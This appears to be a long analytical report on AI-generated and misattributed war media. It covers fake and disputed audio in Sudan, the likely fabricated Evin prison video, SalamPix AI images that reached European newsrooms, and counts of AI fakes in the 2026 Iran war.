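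The 10.3% is a share of labels, although Mohamed once describes it as a share of comments. The published percentages fit a total of 146 labels, spread over 87 distrustful comments. If no comment received the AI label twice, the two shares are:

15 ÷ 146 = 10.3% of labels

15 ÷ 87 = 17.2% of distrustful comments

That is still a small minority, and it includes comments such as "It's obviously fake", which mention no technical sign of fakery.

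The 9.4% who trusted Gould's post are a poor measure of how many people the recording fooled, because Mohamed counted a comment as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the story around it. By the same arithmetic, 24 of the 87 distrustful comments objected to Gould's story but either accepted the recording or did not question it. One of them argued that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned stood near military sites and that the army should use them before the RSF bombed them. With the ten people who trusted the post, that makes 34 of 106 (32%) who gave no sign of doubting the fake order to attack civilians.

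The replies to Ardol fit Mohamed's conclusion less well. At least 45 of the 96 distrustful comments disputed that AI had made the recording. One commenter pointed to three speakers, a navigation device in the background and moments when two voices overlapped, and argued that AI could not yet produce all that. This technical argument was reasonable in 2023, though newer software may make it obsolete. Others relied on Ardol's reputation, demanded that he stand by his words or told him he was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

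Distrusting a source can also be reasonable. Professional fact-checkers consider who posted a clip, and a false statement in its caption is a good reason to doubt the rest. The labels cannot distinguish a sensible judgement about a source from hostility towards it.

The sample is also narrow, covering two posts on one platform in a country where social media users make up 7.2% of the population. Comments that please one side tend to get more likes, so choosing the most-liked ones probably makes the audience look more partisan than it was. Mohamed acknowledges that people who comment may be more political than those who only read. No one asked the commenters whether they believed the recording, and a person who wrote only "We fully support our Sudanese military" may also have noticed a robotic voice. Mohamed devised the categories while reading the comments and reports no independent check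 by a second coder.

### The rumour of Hemedti's death

In both cases, the evidence mostly matched what people wanted to believe out of political loyalty. The al-Burhan recording was fake, as army supporters wanted, and Ardol's was real, as his critics wanted. A harder test is a genuine recording that many people want to be fake, such as one of Hemedti's voice.

Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that any new recording of him was AI-generated. Others suggested a twin or a humanoid robot. On 22 May 2023 the RSF released an audio message from him. The forensic case file *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023) describes analyses by two companies. DeepMedia cut the recording into overlapping two-second pieces and ran them through its detector, which rated the message authentic with 98% confidence. Medex Forensics found stretches of complete digital silence,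 which suggested that somebody had at least edited the file.

DeepMedia said that it had not trained the detector on several voice generators, including some voice-conversion tools, and that its analysis did not cover messages spliced together from old recordings. The second limit mattered most for this rumour, because a message spliced from a dead man's old speeches would also contain authentic speech. The analysis made AI generation unlikely but could not prove that Hemedti was alive in May 2023. He was alive then, and AFP still described him as the RSF's leader in November 2025.

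Mohamed cites a Beam Reports survey on the rumour that Hemedti was dead. Of 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumour, 52.6% believed the video was real, while the rest distrusted it or were unsure. In a larger group of 557, a third said the news of his death had made them happy. This fits the idea that people believed what they wanted to believe, but the figures do not show whether those who were happy were the ones who doubted the video.

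Technical language also helped keep the rumour alive. According to Sudan Tribune, a prominent pro-army commentator broadcast an analysis of Hemedti's "voiceprint" and movements at an official appearance and declared him a robot or a surgically altered double. Ardol seems to have used the rumour too. He wrote in his denial that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased", which Mohamed reads as a reference to Hemedti.

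A better detector would not have convinced everyone who believed this story, and Mohamed found that Sudanese fact-checkers already face accusations of bias. Mohamed recommends giving them tools that work with Sudanese dialects, WhatsApp numbers where people can forward suspicious recordings, and money to publish corrections on radio and television, which could reach people who heard a rumour offline. Mohamed is more cautious about exercises that show people sample fakes in advance, because similar training has sometimes made participants more suspicious of everything without making them better at telling true from false.

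## The Evin prison video: a likely fake broadcast within the hour

Commenters in Sudan judged recordings mostly by who had posted them. Professional fact-checkers also test the footage itself, but on 23 June 2025 the BBC applied the usual tests and confirmed a video that was probably fake. It showed an explosion at the gate of Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel did bomb the prison that day, and the bombs destroyed the gate.

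### From an anonymous account to the BBC

The strikes lasted from 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. Tehran time, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025), which draws on satellite images, heat readings, witnesses and the first posts online. At 12:05 p.m., before the strikes ended, an account called @KarNiloufar posted six seconds of grainy black-and-white footage on X that seemed to come from a security camera. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a Citizen Lab investigation, found that the first authentic video of the aftermath appeared on X one minute later.

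Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, then shared the clip. The long number in the address of an X post encodes the time of posting, so anyone can work out the gap between two posts by subtracting one number from the other and dividing by 4,194,304. For @KarNiloufar's post and Sa'ar's, the sum is:

(1,937,083,300,373,541,216 − 1,937,067,028,885,770,497) ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 3,879,425 milliseconds, or about 65 minutes.

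Sa'ar therefore posted at about 1:10 p.m., 52 minutes after the last strike. Alimardani and Gregory name Sky News and the BBC among the outlets that shared the footage immediately. The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD also used it, and The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran's notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges* introduced it with the words "This is the moment". Iranian state media ran it too, so Israel and Iran seemed to agree that it was real, though both could have copied it from social media.

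The BBC took the clip down the same day. In a note under *Israel says it struck Tehran's Evin prison and Fordo access routes*, its editors wrote, "We initially verified the video through geolocation and recency checks", but said they now suspected that AI had been used and were working with forensic experts. The New York Times told readers that the clip "appears to have been digitally manipulated", and ARD also deleted it.

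The Chronicle's *Israel says it struck Tehran's Evin prison and Fordo access routes*, a Ghanaian reprint of the BBC article, did not include these corrections and kept the sentence about CCTV footage of an explosion at the gate. The accounts that had spread the clip also put it into a fake news bulletin with BBC Persian's branding.

### Why the checks passed

A check is useful only if a fake would probably fail it. Suppose that 95% of authentic clips pass geolocation and only 5% of old clips from other places do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a clip is authentic rather than recycled by 95 ÷ 5 = 19. But a fake made from a photograph of the right building will pass about as often as an authentic clip. The multiplier is then about 95 ÷ 95 = 1, so even a correct geolocation doesn't help the analyst distinguish the two. These percentages are illustrative, but most steps in checking a strike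 video have the same problem.

The Evin clip showed a real gate that anyone could find on Google Street View. The clip was new, so nobody had posted it before the strike. Israel confirmed the attack, and residents' videos of smoke over the prison were authentic. These facts established that Israel had bombed Evin on 23 June, but not that a camera had recorded the gate exploding.

The best evidence that the video was fake is that Malashenko matched it to a picture Voice of America's Persian service had published in May 2023, apparently taken from an X post that January. Both show the same tiles missing from the left side of the entrance and the same bare shrubs. Photographs of the actual damage show trees and bushes in full leaf, as expected in June. Another match, with a 2021 article, is less well documented, but either date would make the picture far too old to show the June damage.

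NZCity's *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), a syndicated report from Australia's ABC, adds that a door's straight lines wobble after the blast. The label in the corner reads "CAMERA 07" in English, although Iran's main language is Persian. CBS News reported that the sign above the door was also wrong.

Hany Farid, the forensic specialist, told the ABC that the video's quality was "too poor for proper analysis using forensics or our models". He thought it more likely than not that somebody had fed the old photograph into an AI video generator. So the evidence that someone fabricated the clip is stronger than the evidence that they used AI to do it. The low quality and the change from colour to black and white also made a reverse image search harder, and both seemed natural in security footage.

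Checking whether the footage matched the season would have exposed the problem on the first day. Asking how an anonymous account had obtained security camera footage from the prison while it was still being bombed might have done so too.

### What the six seconds left out

The video showed one neat explosion at a gate, but Human Rights Watch identified eight apparent impact sites across the 43-hectare compound. It could not confirm from low-resolution satellite images that a bomb had landed at each one. The BBC's *'I thought it was the end of my life'* reports at least six projectiles and 28 damaged buildings. The strikes hit the clinic, the visitation hall, the central kitchen and areas around the cells.

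The strikes came during visiting hours. Iranian officials said they killed 80 people, including 42 prison staff and five inmates. The other 33 included visitors and neighbours. Amnesty International's *Iran* names Leila Jafarzadeh, 35, who had gone to the prosecutor's office inside the prison to post bail for her husband, and Mehrangiz Imanpour, a 61-year-old painter who was walking home nearby.

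The clip was misleading even about the gate. The real strike almost totally destroyed the main entrance and flattened the visitors' information building beside it, where families often brought clothes and medicine. A witness described a crater there to Human Rights Watch, and several injured and possibly dead people.

Israel's military called the attack a "targeted strike" on a symbol of oppression and said it had taken steps to limit harm to civilians. It also alleged that Iran used the prison for intelligence work against Israel. Human Rights Watch found no evident military target and called the attack an apparent war crime. Viewers who saw only Sa'ar's post would have seen a clip that fitted Israel's account and nothing that fitted Human Rights Watch's. None of these investigations measured whether the clip changed anyone's opinion of the attack.

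### Who made it

Fittarelli and colleagues link @KarNiloufar to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023 but had hardly posted before January 2025. At 12:36 p.m. on the day of the strikes, the network began telling people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners, and some accounts added that the area was safe. One of these posts got 46,000 views, but the others got almost none, and the campaign failed to bring people to the prison.

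The researchers think an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one most likely ran the network, but they could not prove it. They also considered the United States and, as a less likely possibility, another government. Their main argument is that the operators seem to have known about the attack in advance. The clip alone is weak evidence of this, because it appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and someone with a photograph of the gate could have generated six seconds of video in that time. A second, professionally edited video, which the account posted within an hour of the last strike, would have been harder to make so quickly.

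Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon (2025) report in *In Mideast, The Warfare Goes Online* that posts in Persian foreshadowed the attack hours beforehand. But the earliest post that Fittarelli and colleagues found from the network about an explosion at Evin came at 11:52 a.m., 35 minutes after the bombing began.

The clip's origin is also uncertain. Farid's company, GetReal, traced the earliest copy to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society". Amnesty International also found that the clip first appeared on Telegram, but could not trace its source. If the Telegram copy came first, @KarNiloufar may have reposted someone else's work. Sa'ar spread the video, but his post does not show that he knew it was fake or that his government made it.

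### A suspicious clip that was probably real

The video of the Borhan Street strike in Tehran's Tajrish district raised more suspicion than the Evin clip, although the evidence for it is better. Forensic experts disagreed about the video, which was a recording of a security-camera screen. Alimardani and Gregory note that it had no original camera data and some odd physical details.

A video of a strike on Tehran is said to have circulated that same day, but what appears to be the same footage came out 18 days later. The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) reports that Iranian state television aired it on 3 July. In the footage, one explosion hits the upper floors of a building, and another at street level throws waiting cars and motorcycles into the air. *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air*, from the Israeli news site Ynet, described the footage's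 authenticity as unverified.

BBC Persian confirmed the video by comparing it with pictures from just after the attack and others from the repair work several days later. Its report *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) adds that a journalist later published a higher-quality version. The Israeli military declined to comment on the explosions. Iranian media reported 12 deaths from the second blast, while Ynet gave a reported toll of 18 for the strike.

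If this was the disputed clip, it was probably authentic. The comparison is not conclusive, because 18 days was plenty of time for a forger to create a matching video from pictures of the wreckage. Matching unpublished details would have been much harder. Some of the repair pictures may have shown such details, but BBC Persian does not say which ones were already public.

The original file from the city's camera system, including the minutes before and after the blasts, could have settled the dispute. Investigators could have compared it with recordings from the same camera on other days, looked for the same cars in footage from neighbouring cameras, and traced the cars' owners. Iranian authorities were best placed to supply most of this, and if the footage was real they had a strong reason to, since they were presenting it as proof of a war crime. The released video was a recording of a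 screen, which gave doubters an easy objection to what was probably good evidence.

### Which pictures were missing

Factnameh's *The First AI War*, published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), suggests one reason why people fake some events and not others. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, expected a flood of old footage when Israel attacked on 13 June. It found none, because residents of Tehran were posting so much graphic material of their own that there was "no vacuum to fill". In the early errors, people instead doubted real images. Some users said that a real photograph of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran came from Syria.

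AI fakes followed within a day, soon after Iran fired missiles at Israel. The Tehran Times, a newspaper with ties to the Iranian state, posted a video of a ruined Tel Aviv from a TikTok account specialising in AI destruction scenes. Other fakes showed Israeli F-35 jets that Iran had supposedly shot down. Iranian officials and media repeated that claim for weeks, until state television withdrew it on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". Supporters of Israel also shared an AI video of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!"

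These fakes filled a gap only in the sense that nobody could film things that had not happened. The Evin clip is a better test because the attack was real and authentic footage of it appeared almost at once, but nobody had a recording of the gate exploding. Plenty of real footage may therefore discourage people from recycling old clips without stopping them from faking the missing shot that everybody wants.

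The evidence for this is thin, since Factnameh gives no counts and other fact-checkers did find old clips during the same war. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes 2003 footage of Baghdad that a TikTok user presented as an attack on Israel on 17 June. It estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes after a story breaks before recycled videos swamp the real ones, and that this window is shrinking. Demand also matters, because people who had just heard that Iran was striking back wanted to see the damage, however much footage of Tehran was already online.

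People have since faked other moments from the same war. In December 2025, a compilation of four supposed security-camera clips of the June strikes spread on X and Facebook. Experts told Full Fact that three were most likely AI-generated and one was probably real. Many copies were blurry, but Full Fact found an earlier version on Instagram that was sharp enough to show the mistakes.

Editors should therefore be especially careful with a clip that shows exactly what their coverage lacks. During the 2026 war, a journalist at the Australian broadcaster SBS who was looking for footage for a story about Iranian prisoners was almost fooled by an AI video of inmates leaving Evin. But an editor who rejected every such clip would also have rejected the Tajrish footage, which showed a previously unseen moment of impact.

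## SalamPix: AI images supplied to newspapers by photo agencies

The Evin clip came from an anonymous X account, so editors had at least one reason to distrust it. But in early 2026, European newsrooms received AI images of Iran from photo agencies they relied on for authentic pictures. The images originated with an Iranian agency called SalamPix, whose material ended up at Der Spiegel, at least nine other German outlets and the Dutch news service RTL Nieuws.

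### How the images travelled

SalamPix supplied Abaca Press, an established French photo agency. Abaca passed the pictures to partner agencies in other countries, which added them to the databases that newsrooms search for photographs. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, report for the German broadcaster DW that RTL Nieuws got three images through ANP, the largest Dutch news agency. Der Spiegel's suppliers were dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, which all got the material from Abaca. An editor who found the same photograph in all three German databases might have mistaken copies of one file for independent confirmation.

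An Iranian photographer admitted supplying images from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, which summarises Der Spiegel's investigation. The Guards are a branch of the armed forces with their own news agencies and media production units. Photo agencies can legitimately distribute pictures from a government press office if they identify the source. A credit naming the Guards would have given editors a reason to check the images more closely.

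The admission explains some of the fakes better than others. The Guards had an obvious interest in an impressive aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, but much less in another SalamPix fake, which showed Iranian security forces firing on protesters. Whoever made that one may simply have wanted to sell a picture of an event that few photographers could reach.

### A tip from Belgium

Belga, the Belgian news agency, was the first to have doubts and tipped off ANP. ANP examined the files' metadata, ran forensic checks and found several signs that images were not authentic. In early March it removed about 1,000 photos of Iran. It suspected only some of them of being fake but blocked the supplier's whole output.

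ANP also warned RTL Nieuws, which took down its three images and published an explanation identifying them. Der Spiegel then asked Neuramancer, a German image forensics company, to analyse five suspicious pictures. Neuramancer classified three as probably AI-generated: the aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the AI image tool Flux 2. The company found nothing wrong with the fifth, a photograph of Iranian schoolgirls.

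Der Spiegel chose the five images because they looked suspicious, so the four-out-of-five result can't be applied to the rest of SalamPix's archive. The traces of Flux 2 also do not show whether somebody invented the explosion or altered a real photograph of one.

Dpa Picture Alliance, Imago and ddp blocked SalamPix, and many agencies sent clients kill notices, which are instructions to stop using an item and remove it. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work, but Abaca had chosen SalamPix as a supplier and distributed its pictures.

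### Gibberish on the wall

DW had also used SalamPix images. It removed all of them, added a correction to each article and had its fact-checkers look for mistakes in the pictures. They marked nine mistakes in a street scene that supposedly showed the aftermath of a missile strike on Tehran. The writing on a wall and a car was not in any language. The walls and windows of one building bulged, and a car and a bus in the corner did not match any existing model.

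The caption dated the picture of the gunman to 8 January 2026, during the protests in Tehran. The gunman wore two different shoes, his shadow did not match his body, and part of his right hand was missing between the thumb and fingers.

The oldest example supposedly showed protesters clashing with security forces in the city of Mahabad in November 2022. Several people had deformed fingers, some of which looked wooden, and the face at the far right was distorted. Baig and Kietzmann call these typical AI errors of that time. This example is the most damaging for the agencies because, if the picture was made in late 2022, SalamPix was distributing AI images more than three years before Belga's tip. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, also found irregularities in older SalamPix pictures.

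An editor who reads Persian could see within seconds that the writing in the street scene was nonsense, but only after enlarging the picture. Each company that handled the picture could assume that another had already done so.

### One check at the door

Agencies vet a supplier when they take it on and then treat everything it sends as verified, writes Paul Melcher, a former executive at the photo agencies Corbis and Gamma, on the website Kaptur. They do this because of the volume. ANP receives about 60,000 images a day from 129 partner agencies, and DW has averaged 140,000 a day from its agencies since the start of 2026. Suppose that someone looked at each image for one minute, twice what Van Ess allows for a quick check of breaking news:

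| | ANP | DW |
|---|---|---|
| Images received per day | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| Hours of checking per day | 1,000 | 2,333 |
| Eight-hour shifts per day | 125 | 292 |
| Staff needed, at five shifts a week each | 175 | 408 |

No newsroom will hire 408 people to check pictures it mostly won't use, but a publisher only has to check the far smaller number it publishes. In *Image Market*, Bauernschmitt's (2026) survey of the German picture trade, picture buyers said their publications used an average of 11,343 images a year, or about 31 a day. Checking each for one minute would take about half an hour a day. The largest user published 400,000 a year, which would take about 18 hours a day, or a little over two shifts. The volume of pictures is therefore a good reason for ANP not to check each one, but not for most of its customers.

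On paper, Melcher argues, the chain is nearly foolproof because a fake has to get past every link. That is true only if the links check independently. Suppose that there are four and that each misses one fake in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one fake in 10,000 reaching the reader.

If only the first company checks and the other three trust it, one fake in ten gets through. Melcher also estimates, without giving a source, that the chain works for about 99.9% of images. Even at that rate, it would fail for 60 of the images ANP receives every day.

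Agencies could keep the efficiency of vetting suppliers and repeat the check regularly on a random sample. If a share *p* of a supplier's pictures is fake and an analyst examines *n* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5% fakes and a sample of 60:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Checking 60 pictures for a minute each would expose such a supplier 95% of the time if the analyst recognises every fake, and 78% of the time if the analyst recognises only half. Sampling all 129 of ANP's partners this way once a month would take 129 hours, or about half a shift a day. This would have worked against SalamPix only if fakes made up a sizeable share of its output. When 1% of the pictures are fake, a sample of 60 has only a 45% chance of including one.

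Newspapers make the same mistake with individual sources. In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf published an AI photo of a woman who had supposedly fled Dubai, along with her story. PetaPixel's *Dutch Newspaper Ran AI Photo of Woman Reportedly Fleeing Dubai* (2026) reports that both came from a lawyer whom the newspaper's deputy editor called a "long-standing source". When the investigative group Bellingcat asked the lawyer for the woman's details, he stopped talking. The newspaper deleted the photo and the passage about her.

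### Where agency privilege ends

German law gives publishers a reason to trust the agencies. Under *Agenturprivileg*, or agency privilege, a publisher that runs material from a recognised agency without checking it is generally not liable if the material turns out to be false. German courts developed this rule over about fifty years, and it does not appear in any statute. The Federal Constitutional Court endorsed it, reasoning that publishers could not report fully and quickly if they had to verify every item themselves.

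According to Kaptur, this protection has limits. Publishers must still take ordinary journalistic care, and more when a report could seriously damage someone's reputation. They lose the protection once they have concrete reasons to doubt the material, and they must quickly remove an item after a correction or kill notice. In the SalamPix case, a German editor who had seen the Dutch reports in early March could no longer rely on the agencies' word for those pictures.

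This arrangement gives publishers a reason not to inspect agency pictures closely. An editor who enlarges the street scene and notices the meaningless writing has a concrete reason for doubt and loses the protection, which an editor who never looks may keep unless a court decides that ordinary care includes looking. The principle also suits text better than pictures from a partner's partner. An agency can question its own reporter about a story, but dpa Picture Alliance was two companies away from whoever supplied the SalamPix files.

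The privilege probably affects habits more than the outcome of lawsuits. A fabricated picture of an explosion in an invented street defames nobody in particular, so few people would have grounds to sue over it. But a picture can mislead readers even if it creates no legal risk for the publisher.

### How often newsrooms make this mistake

Bauernschmitt, a professor at Hannover University of Applied Sciences and Arts, found that 23.6% of 225 picture buyers had at some point unintentionally published AI-generated images or videos, up from 18.6% a year earlier. Only about half of the buyers in the survey worked in journalism, and more than a quarter worked in advertising or public relations. Melcher presents the figure as a share of media outlets, from a survey of 534 people, but that total includes 281 photographers and 21 people from picture agencies, who did not answer the question.

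In numbers of people, the increase is small:

2025: 18.6% of 226 ≈ 42 people

2026: 23.6% of 225 ≈ 53 people

The two groups were not random samples, because professional associations invited people to take part. Even if they had been, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five with no real change. Respondents also reported whether this had *ever* happened, so the total should rise over time even if newsrooms made mistakes at a constant rate.

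The true figure could be higher for other reasons. People who never discovered their mistake would have answered no. The survey also closed on 28 February 2026, the day the war began, so it largely missed the SalamPix affair. But many of the mistakes may have had nothing to do with news. Adobe's stock library, for example, offered about 432 million AI-generated images in March 2026, nearly half its collection, and an editor could easily pick one to illustrate an article about gardening. The survey supports the claim that such accidents are common among German picture buyers, but it doesn't measure how many readers saw a fabricated picture of a war.

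### Making the agencies pay

Some German magazines have reportedly asked agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fakes they supply. A sensible argument for this is that Abaca could have checked a SalamPix picture once for all its later customers, whereas ten newspapers would each have had to pay for the same check. Agencies also choose their suppliers and can demand original files from them, which a newspaper usually can't.

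Melcher objects that such letters make one party in the supply chain responsible for all the checking and give the others no reason to check. He also calls agencies the cleanest part of the chain, citing Bauernschmitt's finding that AI images made up only 0.015% of their stock. That figure covers 12 agencies, which knew of 3,050 AI-generated images among their 20.7 million. An undetected SalamPix fake would have counted as an ordinary photograph. The 23.6% doesn't show that publishers are to blame either, because publishers also print fakes that agencies supply.

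Melcher comes from the agency trade, and dpa Picture Alliance, one of the companies that distributed SalamPix pictures, paid for the survey. His point about incentives is still good, and the survey contains a better argument for it than his. The median turnover of the seven agencies that disclosed it was €250,000 a year. One large claim could close such a business, so a cautious owner would drop suppliers in war zones first. Dividing liability would be fairer. Agencies could be liable for failing to recheck their suppliers, and publishers for errors anyone could see by enlarging the picture.

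### Three years, then a few days

Melcher concludes that the system did its job "in correction, after publication", but "not in prevention". One agency noticed the problem, another confirmed it, and warnings went out to customers across Europe. He compares the affair with older scandals. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times dismissed Brian Walski within a day for merging two frames into one front-page picture. In 2006 Reuters withdrew all 920 photographs by Adnan Hajj after he darkened the smoke over Beirut. In 2008 the Revolutionary Guards added a fourth missile to a picture to hide a failed launch. AFP distributed the picture around the world, and The New York Times exposed the alteration within a day.

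These examples can't show how often the trade corrects itself, because all of them are fakes that somebody caught. The Mahabad picture suggests that many more may still be in archives, since it apparently went unnoticed for more than three years despite its wooden fingers. The agencies reacted well once warned, but their routine checks had failed for years, and the warning came only because someone at Belga became suspicious.

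A kill notice also reaches only the agency's customers. It doesn't remove screenshots from Telegram, and a reader who saw the picture in January is unlikely to return to the article and see the correction. Iranian forces did kill protesters that winter. Estimates range from 7,000 to 36,500 civilians, according to The Decoder. Anyone who wants to deny those killings can now point to the gunman picture, a fake that respected agencies distributed.

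### The photographers behind the block

Blocking all of SalamPix was a reasonable emergency measure. Checking ANP's 1,000 pictures at an hour each would take 125 eight-hour shifts, and customers needed an answer at once. But the block also removed any authentic work in the archive. SalamPix had supplied the photograph of schoolgirls that passed Neuramancer's tests as well as the picture of an imaginary aircraft carrier.

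If agencies extended such a block to other Iranian suppliers, they would lose important evidence. Erfan Kouchari photographed the damage in Tehran's Niloofar Square after a strike on 1 March 2026. He worked for the state-linked Student News Network, and his pictures reached The Guardian and The Telegraph through Parspix and Abaca, as Tech Policy Press' *How AI content detection is being weaponized in the Iran war* describes. The pictures were authentic, although an X user soon called them AI-generated. A rule against state-affiliated sources, or against Iranian pictures from Abaca, would have kept them out of both newspapers.

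Independent photographers have few other ways to reach foreign readers. In August 2026 the photojournalist Yalda Moaiery learned that she had been sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to Arab News' *Iranian photojournalist faces 15 years in prison over images, reporting* (2026). The authorities used a law, passed after the 2025 war with Israel, that they say is meant to combat espionage and cooperation with hostile states. Parliament has also approved the outline of a bill that would criminalise various dealings with "hostile" foreign media, RFE/RL's *Iran's Parliament Moves On Bill That Could Turn Foreign Contact* reports.

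Agencies could quarantine a blocked supplier's pictures and release those whose photographers can supply the original files. Cameras that digitally sign their files may eventually make this easier. Agencies would have to keep the files secret to protect the photographers.

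## Fake strikes and fake satellite images in the Iran war of 2026

Most fakes about the Iran war went straight onto X, TikTok and Facebook, unlike the SalamPix pictures, which reached readers through newspapers whose editors had a chance to stop them. The European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* reports that on 4 March, the war's fifth day, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify wrote that the war "might have already broken the record" for viral AI fakes in a conflict. Several organisations soon published counts, which range from eight to more than a billion because the organisations counted different things.

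### What each count measures

Reporters at The New York Times found "over 110 unique A.I.-generated images and videos" from the first two weeks of the war, according to *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson, 2026). They counted each fake once, however many times people copied it. The true number must be higher, since the reporters could list only the fakes they came across and recognised.

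*AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026), published in March by the British fact-checking group Full Fact, listed at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images, so AI accounted for about a third of the 23 items. The group also published 17 full fact checks of viral posts. Judging by its descriptions, ten dealt with authentic pictures or footage that people had misdescribed, and seven with fabricated material. One of the ten showed the 2015 warehouse explosion in China, which people had already shared with false captions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and after Iran fired missiles at Israel in October 2024. The sample is small, but it suggests that even in this war, many people who wanted to fake an explosion still used images of an old one.

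Wirtschafter's analysis for Brookings (2026), a Washington research institute, gives a much larger figure. X publishes every Community Note that volunteers write, including the many that never appear under a post. Wirtschafter searched these notes for words connected with AI and found more than 5,000 written since the war began. The share of notes containing such words rose from 1.5% around the US election of November 2024 to between 7% and 8% in the two months before the analysis came out.

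Wirtschafter cautions that a note mentioning AI does not establish that AI was used. Each note is one volunteer's opinion, and the volunteer may have trusted a poor detector or disliked what the video showed. A volunteer may also mention AI only to defend a real video against the claim that it is fake, and several volunteers may write notes about the same post. Wirtschafter thinks the liar's dividend probably explains some of the notes.

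The search terms add some noise. They include "bot", which can describe an automated account that posts only real footage, and "palm", the name of an old Google language model, which would also match a note about a fire on Dubai's Palm Jumeirah. "Ai" is also an ordinary Italian word meaning "to the", and the search would miss Spanish notes that use "IA" instead. Errors like these would have affected the 2024 figure too, so they can hardly explain a fivefold rise. People on X were arguing about AI far more often than in 2024, and the war was only one of several reasons. The number of notes about AI had already been climbing for about two months, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence connected to immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

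Cyabra, a company that sells analysis of online disinformation, produced the highest count of fakes. Its *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports more than 37,000 pieces of "AI-generated or manipulated" content in the first week alone, with more than 145 million views, about 72% of them on TikTok. Each piece averaged roughly 3,900 views. The company probably counted copies, since Times reporters found only about 110 distinct fakes in twice the time. "Manipulated" content can also include edits made without AI. Cyabra attributes the material to a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign with tens of thousands of fake accounts.

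The billion is a count of views. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Its analysts identified 41 pro-Iranian accounts on X, in two networks that they named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. They then added up the views of everything these accounts posted between 28 February and 27 March:

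772 million + 370 million = 1.14 billion views.

The total includes posts that needed no AI. The most popular one from BRICS4CLICKS listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. ISD does not give a separate figure for the AI fakes, but it names several that drew millions of views.

### Who posted the fakes

In the war's first days, a video spread that supposedly showed a crowd in Bahrain looking up at a skyscraper burning after an Iranian attack. Accounts associated with the Iranian government shared it, according to *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Journal. The clip was AI-generated. Two cars on the left seem stuck together, and a man's elbow moves through a backpack. But Iranian missiles had hit buildings in Bahrain, so people who followed the news had good reason to find the video plausible.

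Fakes like this one supported Iranian state media's exaggerated claims about the damage Iran had done. *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* (Ward, 2026) quotes Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar and thinks the exaggeration may have been meant to make the Gulf states push for de-escalation. Iran's embassy in Austria also posted an AI image of a blood-spattered schoolbag after the real strike on a school in Minab. The Jerusalem Post describes a study of at least 61 accounts affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards that had posted about Scottish independence and switched to war propaganda as soon as the fighting began.

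Forgers also illustrated official claims. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* recounts that AI images of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire spread across social media after the Revolutionary Guards announced they had attacked it. The United States said the attack had failed and the ship was undamaged. President Trump said he had called his generals to ask whether videos of the burning carrier were real. He then wrote that the ship "was not even shot at", which goes further than saying an attack failed.

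The president could check with a phone call, but everyone else had to either trust one of the two warring parties or look for mistakes in the picture, such as the wrongly drawn deck lines that Tuquero noticed in a similar fake. According to The New York Times, style was another clue, because people usually film real strikes from a distance and at night, while many of the fakes looked like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles.

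Israel and the United States also published AI-generated or heavily edited videos. Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video in which he seemed to urge Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak, to take to the streets and overthrow their government. Spanish fact-checkers at VerificaRTVE found that the footage was real but the voice was AI-generated, according to EBU. Unlike the fake Zelensky surrender, the video carried Netanyahu's own message, but it still showed him speaking Farsi when he had not. Twomey and colleagues had advised public bodies against such videos in 2023. Later in March, many users insisted that an authentic video of Netanyahu was AI-generated and that he was dead.

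The White House mixed footage of airstrikes with clips from the video games Call of Duty and Grand Theft Auto. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* cites research that found more than two billion impressions for AI content promoting the war. The Reuters Institute distinguishes openly artificial material that promotes a view of the war from fakes meant to be believed. Iran's Lego-style cartoons about the United States and Israel are openly artificial. The two billion impressions and ISD's billion views may both include a great deal of material that fooled nobody, so they can't be used to tell which side deceived more people.

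The Russia-aligned Operation Overload also spread videos that impersonated news outlets and intelligence agencies. In one, a warning falsely attributed to Israeli intelligence told Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay indoors.

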